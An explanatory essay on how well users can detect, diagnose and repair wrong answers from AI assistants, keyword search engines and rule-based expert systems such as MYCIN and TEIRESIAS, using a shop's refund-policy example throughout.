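# Whether users can diagnose why an AI assistant gave a wrong answer

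## What does it mean to find out why an answer was wrong?

An AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most assistants now run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write an answer one piece of a word at a time. A wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. The person who gets it may want to know which part of the process went wrong and what to change. People have asked the same question about search engines and older rule-based programs, and how well they can answer it depends a good deal on the kind of system.

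Suppose a shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. In April a customer buys shoes, asks the shop's AI assistant how long the refund period is, and gets the answer "30 days".

Detection is noticing that the answer is wrong, for instance because the customer's receipt gives 14 days. Diagnosis is finding which part of the process made it wrong. The assistant might have drawn on last year's help page, for example. Repair is changing something to get the right answer, either now or the next time somebody asks. A person does all three, while error legibility is a property of the system, the extent to which it lets its user see where a mistake arose.

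Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) borrow a similar distinction from software engineering in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. A failure is the bad output that a user can see, and a fault is its underlying cause. They want users to find faults partly to rule out "lucky guesses". For example, an assistant that took its "14 days" from a competitor's website would be right about the shoes but still have a fault.

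### Four kinds of system

A keyword search engine matches the words in a query against the words in its documents and returns a ranked list of documents. It doesn't write an answer, so a customer who searches for "refund period" has to open a page and pick out the number themselves.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if the order is less than 30 days old, allow the refund". When the shop's refund period changes on 1 March, somebody at the shop has to update that number. If nobody does, the system keeps using 30 days, and the mistake is in one line that a person could in principle point to.

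In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The model receives the question, any earlier messages and the documents, and this text is called its context.

A language model can also answer from memory, with no documents in its context. The answer then comes from the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusted. The weights contain no entry for "refund period" that anyone could look up. Some products search for one question and answer the next from memory.

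### One wrong answer, six possible faults

The customer sees the same "30 days" whatever went wrong behind it. The fault could lie in any of these places:

| Where the fault lies | How the assistant arrives at 30 | A repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The customer gives no purchase date, and the assistant treats the order as one from February | Ask again and give the date |
| Missing source | The shop never added the new policy to the collection, and the model fills the gap with a common figure | Add the policy |
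| Outdated source | The search returns last year's page | Take down or replace that page |
| Misread source | The page reads "14 days (30 before 1 March)" and the model picks the wrong number | Reword the page |
| Slip in reasoning | The model has the right page but places an April order before the change | Correct that step, or have the model recheck the dates |
| Old fact in memory | There is no document in the context, and the model learned "30" from older text | Put the current policy into the context |

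A repair that fixes one fault often does not fix another. Taking down last year's page does not help if the model answers from memory, and asking a more careful question does not help if the old page is the only one in the collection. If the old page is in the collection and the model would also answer 30 from memory, removing just one of these sources may not change the answer. The customer can rephrase the question or paste in the policy, but only the shop can take down a page, so a customer who diagnoses the fault correctly may only be able to report it.

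### Each can succeed without the others

Detection, diagnosis and repair don't have to happen in order. The customer with the receipt has detected the mistake without knowing its cause. A shop employee who comes across last year's page while tidying the collection has found a fault before anyone has noticed a wrong answer. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a customer who asks again may get the right answer, "14 days", without anyone learning why the first answer was wrong.

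A language model's wrong answer can sometimes be fixed without locating the fault, although Khanna and colleagues describe locating a fault as necessary for a fix, if perhaps not enough. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran automatic repairs on questions that RAG systems had already got wrong. Starting over without a diagnosis fixed between 6.9% and 16.6% of the failures, depending on the set-up. In their own method, a small language model classifies and locates the fault, which then gets a repair meant for its class: rewording the answer, reasoning afresh over the same documents, or running a new search. This fixed 22.1% of the failures where the diagnosis agreed with a larger model's label, and 10.5% where the two disagreed. The gap appears within every class of fault, so it is not just because hard faults are hard to classify. Diagnosis helped, but even when it was correct,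 as far as the larger model could judge, more than three quarters of the answers stayed wrong.

No people took part in that experiment, but *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) tested 45 non-experts. They watched videos of a simulated household robot failing to fetch an object, and after each video they answered separate questions about which action had failed and what would fix it. One group got no explanation, a second read only which action had failed, for example "Could not move its arm to the desired object", and a third also read the cause, in this case that the object was too far away. Either kind of explanation helped people name the failed action, but people who also read the cause chose the right fix significantly more often than those who read only the action. This suggests that knowing where a system failed is not enough to know why it failed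 there.

The same complaint turns up with current assistants. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked being able to follow an AI agent (a language model that acts through other software) step by step, but one objected that the agent did not explain "why it chose that [specific] option" when it had several.

Das and colleagues had an advantage that an assistant's user lacks. They wrote the explanations themselves, and knew exactly what they had broken.

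### Checking an answer and explaining its origin

The receipt proves that "30 days" is wrong, but it doesn't show where the 30 came from. A log that lists last year's page among the documents the model received is evidence about how the system reached its answer. It is not conclusive, because the model might have produced 30 from memory without using the page. To find out, somebody would have to replace the page and see whether the answer changes.

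Explanations make it easy to confuse finding out that an answer is wrong with finding out why. Language models tend to give supporting details with an answer, even when no one asks for them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that these details support the answer but do not necessarily reveal what led the model to give it. The details can still help users find errors. If the assistant adds that the policy page allows returns for 30 days, the customer can open the page, see that the limit is 14 days and discard the answer. The customer still does not know how the assistant reached it.

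The missing property is faithfulness, which means that an explanation, a citation or a piece of written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing such an account is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two with an imaginary system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go together with correct decisions. The highlights would help people detect a wrong decision but not diagnose it, because they have nothing to do with how the system decided.

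Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither better performance by users nor people's opinion of an explanation can show that it is faithful, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

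Language models' explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes to how developers train the models. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Plausibility may do more harm when people try to diagnose an error. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners who discussed AI-written reports on failed tests warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could point them at irrelevant causes and keep influencing the investigation after they had put the report aside. In the shop, an employee might take down last year's page because the assistant's explanation named it. If the 30 had actually come from the model's memory, the next customer would get the same wrong answer.

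### What most experiments measure

Much of the research on people and AI advice is about overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes related terms. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as agreeing with the AI or switching to its answer. A customer may distrust a shop's AI assistant but use it anyway because there is nobody to phone. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

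Even appropriate reliance, the most demanding of these, requires only that the user correctly accept or reject the answer. The customer who rejects "30 days" because of the receipt and one who rejects it on a hunch both get full marks.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by measuring whether a model's justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, because otherwise a person who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90%. In a small trial, 19 students judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems and were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. This still tests only whether students can detect errors, since a student could judge an answer correctly without knowing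 which line of the working had failed. Kim and colleagues likewise recorded the reliance, accuracy and confidence of 308 people, none of which required them to have a view on where an error came from.

Practice at finding an AI's faults may not change these measures as expected either. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's advice. Some of them first practised "debugging" the AI by correcting the words it had highlighted and judging whether its advice was right, with feedback on both. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. People who rely on an AI less in general can accept fewer of its wrong answers without understanding it any better.

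To measure diagnosis, an experimenter has to ask what the fault was and also know the answer, which is difficult. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, point out that most tests of fault-finding by AI compare the diagnosis with an annotator's opinion, and cite a finding that always naming the last step scores 67–96% on existing tests. They instead test a diagnosis by rerunning the task with a correction. AI agents handle refunds and recalls for a simulated online retailer, where one of the traps is an outdated policy beside the current one. A second model reads the record of a failed run and proposes a replacement action for one step. The program restores the situation just before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue, repeating this five times. Canale and Soulis then subtract the agent's success rate when it repeats its original action, to correct for reruns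 that would have succeeded by chance. The highest-scoring of 13 models improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on this measure.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at this but the weakest of five models at a related task, in which it watched runs as they happened and could step in once, without knowing whether they would fail. The live task requires detection as well as diagnosis, which may partly explain the difference. These results are about models, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action can rescue a run without undoing the original cause. Still, whether acting on the diagnosis changes the outcome is a good standard for human studies.

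### Who the ordinary user is

An ordinary user is someone who uses an assistant for their own purposes, sees only what it shows on screen, and has no training in machine learning. Both the customer and the employee who wrote the refund policy are ordinary users. The employee knows the subject perfectly and can edit the help pages, but can't see any more of the model than the customer can. Developers can read code and logs, but they also have trouble finding out why an answer was wrong. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on 13,602 documented faults in 40 systems, suggests that weak error handling and sparse logging often hide the cause of quite simple mistakes.

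Studies differ in how closely their participants match this description. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices. Khanna and colleagues wanted people who knew the domain, a strategy game. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help general users find errors in a model's written reasoning, but worked out its requirements with nine people who already knew such models very well.

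Newcomers may not recognize a mistake as a mistake. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background or long experience of language models treated nonsensical answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and found the answers uncanny. Someone who sees a wrong answer that way has little reason to look for a cause such as an outdated page.

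## Can people tell why a keyword search failed?

A search engine looks like the easiest of the four systems to diagnose, because the customer can see both the words they typed and the pages that came back. How easy it actually is depends on what the engine does with those words before it returns the pages.

### Exact matching

In Boolean search, the user joins words with AND, OR or NOT, and the engine returns every page that meets the condition. Suppose the shop's help site has five short pages:

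| Page | Text |
|---|---|
| A (current) | Refund period: 14 days |
| B (last year's) | Refund period: 30 days |
| C | Returning shoes: keep the box |
| D | Sale shoes: refund as store credit |
| E | Gift cards: no refunds |

A search for "refund AND period AND shoes" finds nothing, because no page contains all three words. If the customer drops "shoes", the search finds pages A and B. If they drop "period" instead, it finds only page D, which is about sale items. Joining the three words with OR finds A, B, C and D. Page E is still missing because it contains "refunds", which exact matching treats as a different word.

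The customer could check each of these results by hand. A post on the blog The Noisy Channel sums up Boolean search as "what you ask is what you get", but adds that people find good Boolean queries extremely difficult to write.

An empty list is harder to interpret. If page A had read "Money back within 14 days" and page B hadn't existed, a search for "refund" would have found nothing, and the customer might have concluded that the shop had no refund policy. In the textbook chapter *Query Specification*, Hearst (2009) quotes an expert searcher who avoids this problem by imagining how somebody would have worded the page. Beginners don't know to do this. In a 1997 study that Hearst cites, novices whose first search failed assumed either that they were bad at searching or that the system didn't have the information. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour,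 Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found similar self-blame among people using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

### Ranked search

Boolean search doesn't put the best page first, which is a problem when thousands of pages match. Ranked search gives each page a score and lists the highest first. One widely used scoring formula is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues published in 1994. Schwartz, in *Understanding the BM25 Full Text Search Algorithm*, gives it in this form, where the sum runs over every word t in the query:

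score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

- f is the number of times the word appears on the page.
- L is the length of the page in words, and Lavg is the average length of all the pages.
- N is the number of pages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight.
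- k₁ sets how soon repeating a word stops adding much to the score, and b sets how strongly the formula marks down long pages. NLP Citations' *Okapi BM25* lists 1.2 to 2.0 as the usual range for k₁ and 0.75 as the usual value of b.

Suppose the help site has grown to 100 pages with an average of 100 words. Ten pages contain "refund" and five contain "period", which gives the two words weights of 2.15 and 2.85. (On the five-page site "refund" would have had a negative weight, as this version of IDF gives any word that appears on more than half the pages.) The current policy page now explains the change at length, while last year's page is short. With k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, a search for "refund period" scores them as follows:

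| | Current policy | Last year's page |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 200 | 50 |
| Times "refund" appears | 2 | 2 |
| Times "period" appears | 1 | 1 |
| Points for "refund" | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Points for "period" | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Score | 4.3 | 7.0 |

The length part is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 200/100) = 2.1. Then 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 2.1) = 1.07, and multiplying by the weight of 2.15 gives 2.3.

Last year's page comes first only because it is shorter, since the formula doesn't use dates. The customer sees the order of the two links but not their scores, and even someone who counted the words on both pages wouldn't know how common "refund" is on the rest of the site. The Noisy Channel says that the short extracts under each link can confirm that a page is relevant but don't show the user why it ranked above other pages with the same words.

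The customer can still find the right page by luck or persistence. Suppose they add "March" to the query, and the word appears twice on the current policy page, on one other page, and not on last year's. The current page now scores 8.3 and moves to the top, while last year's stays at 7.0. The customer has fixed the search without learning that page length caused the problem.

Many people never get as far as working out why a search failed. According to *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of about a billion queries to AltaVista, an early web search engine, found that users mostly looked at only the first ten results and seldom changed their queries.

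### Changes the user doesn't see

A search engine may also alter the query before it looks for anything. It might remove very common words, or add other forms of a word, so that "refund" also finds "refunds". This would have rescued page E. Muramatsu and Pratt (2001), in *Transparent Queries*, tested whether people could work out what such changes had done. Fourteen participants predicted the results of set queries and then saw what two different search engines returned. Hearst gives the counts:

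| Hidden difference | Query | How many could explain the results |
|---|---|---|
| Engine requires all the words, or any of them | scuba snorkel arooba | 6 came close, 3 of them only by comparing the two lists; 3 more could explain only the engine that required all the words |
| Engine drops common words | to be or not to be | 3 suggested that it had dropped them |
| Engine adds other forms of a word | run | 3 |
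| Engine takes word order into account | fire boat / boat fire | 5, vaguely |

The deliberate misspelling of "Aruba" made the engine that required every word return nothing. "To be or not to be" consists entirely of common words, so an engine that dropped them had nothing left to search for. Ten of the 14 participants had expected Shakespeare. When they saw no results, three assumed that the engine had no literature in its collection, or at least had a different collection. They blamed a missing source, but the problem was how the engine had processed the query. Someone who makes this mistake will probably try another search engine, even though adding a few words to the query might be enough.

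Muramatsu and Pratt picked queries and engines that exaggerated the effects of hidden query changes, so it's hard to tell how often these changes mislead people in everyday searching. Hearst concludes that two of these changes, adding word forms and using word order, can improve results even for people who don't know about them, but that dropping common words is riskier.

Muramatsu and Pratt also built a tool, again called Transparent Queries, that briefly told users what the engine had done to their query. They thought this feedback was useful but suspected that letting people control the changes directly would help more.

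### Seeing the changes and controlling them

Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin had already compared seeing a search engine's changes to a query with controlling them in 1996. They used relevance feedback, in which the searcher marks some results as relevant and the engine adds words from those documents to the query. As Koenemann describes in *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback*, 64 complete novices searched 75,000 Wall Street Journal articles in two 20-minute tasks. The four groups used the same engine and differed only in their relevance feedback. The first group had none. The second had it but couldn't see the added words, the third could see them, and the fourth could also edit the list.

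Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999) give the results in *Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems*. Precision here is the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant.

| Added words | Precision | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | 8.2 |
| Hidden | In between | 7.7 |
| Shown | In between | 8.8 |
| Shown and editable | Highest | 5.8 |

The people who could edit the words found significantly better results than those without feedback and needed significantly fewer rounds. Total search time hardly differed between the groups. People who could see the added words but not edit them took slightly more rounds than people who never saw them, possibly because they noticed unsuitable words but could remove them only by marking different documents and trying again.

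So information about what a system did seems much more useful when the user can act on it. Telling a shop's customer that the search engine added "returns" to their query helps little if they can't remove the word. But the experiment measured how well people searched and didn't test whether they could explain a bad result.

This kind of control may have limited benefits. Belkin reports in *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective* that most other studies of relevance feedback with real users had negative results, because people tended not to use it when they had the choice. Belkin's group later had more success with a system that suggested words for people to add to their queries without first asking them to judge documents.

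### What people believe about search engines

For *Investigating searchers’ mental models to inform search explanations*, Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people about their mental models of web search, meaning how they thought search engines choose and order results. They also interviewed 11 others face to face. Participants understood popularity, wording and personalization well, but understood little about recency (how new a page is) or diversity (mixing different kinds of results). They also had wrong ideas about companies paying for a higher place.

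In the refund example, someone who has never thought about how a search engine treats old pages has less reason to wonder whether the top result is out of date.

People were familiar with the concepts that search engines already label on the page, such as advertisements, so Thomas and colleagues suggest that more labels might help. But people may also know these concepts because search engines label the things that are easiest to understand.

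Experience doesn't seem to correct the misunderstandings either. In *Mental Models*, Mlilo (2010) repeated a study from 2000 with 80 volunteers, who searched for answers and drew pictures of how they thought a search engine worked. The 2010 group took less than half the time of the earlier group and almost half as many steps, and more of their answers were right. Their drawings had changed much less clearly. Of 17 features the researchers looked for, seven had become more common and seven less common. Mlilo still judged that people's mental models had improved slightly, but the journal version, *Changes in users’ mental models of Web search engines after ten years*, describes them as still largely inaccurate and incomplete.

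Some of the gain must have come from the search engines, which also improved in those ten years. The comparison can't separate their improvement from any improvement in people's skill, so it doesn't establish that people learned to search without learning how search works.

### Is keyword search legible after all?

These studies suggest that keyword search does badly if legibility means that people can explain a ranking. But ordinary users rarely need to explain one. A customer who wants to know how long the refund period is can check the pages in the results. If they open last year's page, they can notice the date at the bottom and go back for another one. They can also change a word and see how the results change. A rough theory, such as "more specific words give better results", is often enough to guide the next attempt. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026)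 describes such folk theories as often incomplete but still useful for prediction. People can also improve with modest help. In *Mix and Match*, a little training in Boolean search made participants better at using AND and OR and, unexpectedly, at choosing search words.

Keyword search also has fewer hidden steps that can go wrong, because the reader works out the answer from the text. If the customer misreads the policy, mixes up the dates or relies on a figure they remember from their last pair of shoes, the mistake is their own. They may not always catch it, but the text they misread is still on the screen, and they can check it without knowing anything about the search engine.

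A failed keyword search is hardest for customers to diagnose when they don't see the page they want. They can inspect a bad result, but from the list alone they can't tell whether the page doesn't exist, uses different words or is too far down. Rewording the query can uncover a page that uses different words, but only someone at the shop can say for certain that the page doesn't exist.

### How search engines have moved on

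Early web search engines used ranking formulas on short queries, and people were confused when the top result for a three-word query contained only one of the words. According to Hearst, requiring every word became the default partly because people found it easier to understand. It also became practical once the web was so large that some page would contain all the words in almost any short query.

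Search engines later moved away from that simple rule. Hearst quotes a Google engineer who said in 2007 that search had gone from "Give me what I typed" to "Give me what I want". Today's engines combine many signals, and some use models trained on examples to rank pages. They can match meaning as well as words, so a search for "refund" can find "Money back within 14 days". This solves one of the worst problems with exact matching, but it also makes experiments with the query less informative, because adding or dropping a word may change nothing, or change the results for reasons the user can't guess.

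In workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants wanted to understand and adjust how a search engine ranks its results. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people without a technical background for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* and found less interest in explanations themselves. Interviewees mostly wanted them for complex or important searches, such as medical ones, and preferred short explanations that would help them improve a query. They found Google's explanations too obvious, but liked being able to give feedback on the results.

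Search engines now place AI-written summaries above the links. A customer who reads "30 days" in a summary and doesn't open a link is relying on a language model to interpret the pages, so any misreading may have come from the model rather than the customer.

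## Could users of rule-based systems trace and correct a mistake?

A rule-based program also interprets the facts for its user, but it can keep a record of every rule it applied. A well-known early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began building in 1972 to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It eventually had about 500 rules, which the researchers got from medical experts.

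### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the bacterium infecting a patient, and looked for rules that could settle it. Any unresolved condition in a rule became a new goal, which MYCIN tried to settle with further rules or by asking the doctor.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example. To identify a bacterium, MYCIN tried Rule 003, which needed to know the bacterium's category, or broader family. Rule 037 could supply that. It concluded that a bacterium probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae family if four things were true:

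- It was gram-negative, which is the result of a laboratory stain.
- It was rod-shaped.
- It could grow with or without oxygen.
- The patient had not caught it in hospital.

MYCIN already had the first three facts, so it asked the doctor about the fourth.

Medical rules seldom hold without exception, so most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. The maximum was 1, and negative numbers counted against the conclusion. Rule 037 had a factor of 0.8. If the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. In this case, the condition that the bacterium could grow with or without oxygen had a certainty of only 0.8. If the other three conditions were certain, the category would get a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

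Often several rules supported the same conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formula for combining two positive factors, X and Y:

combined certainty = X + Y × (1 − X)

Suppose one rule supports E. coli with a certainty of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

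### What WHY and HOW printed

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to find out what the answer was for, or HOW to find out where an earlier conclusion had come from. After the question about the hospital, the commands worked like this:

| Command | What MYCIN printed, in short |
|---|---|
| WHY | The answer would help determine the category, followed by Rule 037 with its three settled conditions and the open one |
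| WHY, a second time | The category would help determine the bacterium's identity, followed by Rule 003 |
| HOW, for the oxygen condition | Rule 027 had given 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it |
| HOW, for the stain | "You said so", with the number of the question that the doctor had answered |

These printouts were faithful because, as it ran, MYCIN stored each goal, the rules it tried and the reason any rule failed. The HOW command looked up the rules that had fired, meaning that their conditions had held and MYCIN had drawn their conclusions. The WHY command displayed the rule MYCIN was trying at that moment. Both commands translated into English the same rules that the program ran, so editing Rule 037 changed both the advice and the explanation. A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced its answer.

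One weak point was that the parts of MYCIN that explained how it selected rules didn't read the selection program itself. Programmers had written these parts, and if somebody had changed how MYCIN selected rules without updating them, some explanations could have been wrong.

The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion. In one case it had ruled out streptococcus because the only rule that could have suggested it, Rule 033, required a round bacterium and this one was a rod. But MYCIN's answers could be long. When a user asked how it had used one fact about oxygen, it listed 17 rules. Three had used the fact, five had failed because of it, and nine would have used it but had also failed.

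### Following a wrong conclusion back to a missing rule

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. In the demonstration, MYCIN lists E. coli and Pseudomonas as the likely causes of an infection, and the expert disagrees.

1. The expert enters the correct answer. Pseudomonas should not be on the list, and two other bacteria, Klebsiella and Proteus, are missing.
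2. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to Pseudomonas. Rule 184 weakly supports Pseudomonas if the bacterium is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen *and its category is unknown*.
3. The expert accepts the rule but replies that it should not have fired here, because MYCIN should have known that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.
4. TEIRESIAS displays two rules that might have established this category and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert replies that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired for this patient.
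5. That leaves a missing rule. The expert types a new one in English, which gives Enterobacteriaceae a certainty of 0.8 if the patient has a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
6. TEIRESIAS misinterprets the two conditions as four, and the expert corrects them. It also suggests a condition about how the bacterium entered the body, because similar rules have one. The expert agrees, and the condition becomes entry through the gut.
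7. TEIRESIAS reruns the case with the answers it has stored. MYCIN now names E. coli, Klebsiella and Proteus.

The new rule corrected all three errors. Once MYCIN had the category, Rule 184 no longer fired, and another rule that had failed could now identify the two missing bacteria. If the expert had rejected an existing rule while tracing the errors, the repair would have been to edit that rule.

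In this procedure, the expert judges whether a particular rule is correct and whether it should have fired, and never has to explain what is wrong with the diagnosis as a whole. But each judgment requires medical knowledge. Someone who knew that Pseudomonas was wrong, but not which category the bacterium belonged to, would have got stuck at the third step.

It was also an easy case. Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule, and he seems to have been the expert too, since TEIRESIAS introduces its suggestion in step 6 with "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis". The session shows that the method can work, but not how often a practising doctor would succeed with it. Davis thought the method suited the later stages of building a system, when only one or a few rules are missing.

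### The same procedure in the shop

Suppose the shop's assistant is a rule-based system with these two rules:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item is neither a gift card nor on sale | The standard refund policy applies |
| 2 | The standard refund policy applies | The refund period is 30 days |

In April the customer asks about the shoes and gets the answer "30 days". The customer types HOW and sees Rule 2, then types it again and sees Rule 1, along with their statement that the shoes were not on sale. The customer's receipt gives 14 days, so Rule 2 must have the wrong number. An employee goes through the same rules, accepts Rule 1, changes the 30 in Rule 2 to 14 and reruns the question. The answer is now "14 days".

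A rule-based assistant's mistakes are about as easy to diagnose as any. The assistant doesn't read pages and has no memory apart from its rules, so users don't have to consider whether it misread a page or remembered an old policy.

But the repair introduced a new mistake. A customer who bought shoes on 25 February and wants to return them on 20 March is still entitled to the old 30 days, and the assistant will now give that customer the wrong answer. The employee couldn't see this from the rerun, which tested only an order from April. The employee should have written two rules, one for orders before 1 March and one for later orders. Davis acknowledges that working out how a new rule affects all the others is difficult, and that he had considered it only briefly in his work on TEIRESIAS.

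### Reasons that the rules leave out

The employee might have avoided the mistake if Rule 2 had included a note about why the number was 30 and which orders it covered. TEIRESIAS prompted users for a short reason with every new rule, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense.

When William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he found that much of the reasoning behind them was missing. His main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN worked well without this explanation, so nobody had included it, and users could not retrieve it with any command.

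Knowing the reason for a rule helps users judge when it shouldn't apply. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows that the rule against the drug protects the child's teeth can decide to break it. Without that reason, the doctor couldn't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or stop their heart.

The rules also didn't record why MYCIN checked things in a particular order. One rule about meningitis, an infection around the brain, checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked whether they were an alcoholic. The people who wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics, and they included the age condition so that MYCIN wouldn't ask a pointless question. In a printout, it looked like medical evidence, the same as the other conditions. The order of the rules themselves often had no medical reason. MYCIN tried them in numerical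 order, which reflected when people had entered them. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked about alcohol before steroids might have looked for a medical explanation that didn't exist.

This made the rules harder to repair. In an earlier version of the work, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. Reorganizing them for a new system took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

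Adding reasons is difficult partly because, as Clancey found, doctors very often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct. A reason can also be useful without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey calls the justifications of rules "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule later but don't prove that it is correct.

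William Swartout tried to capture the reasons for a program's steps while the program was being written. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he points out that programmers need this knowledge to write the code but don't put it into the code. He tested his system, XPLAIN, on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. XPLAIN generated the advice program from medical facts and general principles and recorded how each part followed from them, so it could give a reason for a step as well as show that the step had happened. People still had to supply the facts and principles, and a mistake in them could end up in both the advice and its justification.

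### Why large rule collections were hard to repair

The shop's employee can read the whole two-rule system in a few seconds. XCON, also called R1, a rule-based system that the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines, grew to 6,200 rules over seven years. About half of its rules changed every year, which at that size is roughly 60 a week. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder and harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, partly to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

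Size would matter less if people could change each rule separately, as designers had hoped. But Schoen, Smith and Buchanan (1988) report that rules in systems built with MYCIN's general framework often had "unforeseen interactions". Rule 184, for example, fires only when the category is unknown, so any new rule that establishes a category can stop it from firing, even if the new rule's author doesn't know about Rule 184. The expert in the TEIRESIAS session wanted this effect, but for another patient it might remove a correct diagnosis.

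Similarly, an employee in the shop could add a 14-day rule and leave the old 30-day rule in place. If a third rule, written for the Christmas season, gives customers the longer period whenever two apply, the assistant would still answer "30 days". HOW would list all three rules, but the Christmas rule might look like sensible generosity to anyone who didn't know why it was written.

The fault can also lie outside the rules. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, eight or nine rules might together support a conclusion with 0.999, and a single rule against it with 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it would use a conclusion in further reasoning. The developers noticed that this sometimes led to wrong inferences,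 and from about 1977 they used a different formula, which gives about 0.99 for the same evidence. Before the change, an expert could have checked every rule in such a case and found no error. As a last resort, TEIRESIAS let experts report that a result was wrong even though they couldn't find an error in the reasoning. Somebody else then had to look for the fault in the program.

### What a trace gives an ordinary user

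The people who repaired these systems were mostly experts. MYCIN's intended users were practising doctors, who knew far more about infections than most people know about anything they ask an AI assistant. Wallis and Shortliffe note that MYCIN's rules often omitted causes that a novice might need to understand a decision, and that it didn't adapt its explanations to the person asking. Users with less knowledge than doctors often had no way to edit the rules. In later work on explanatory debugging, Todd Kulesza tried to give ordinary users that ability.

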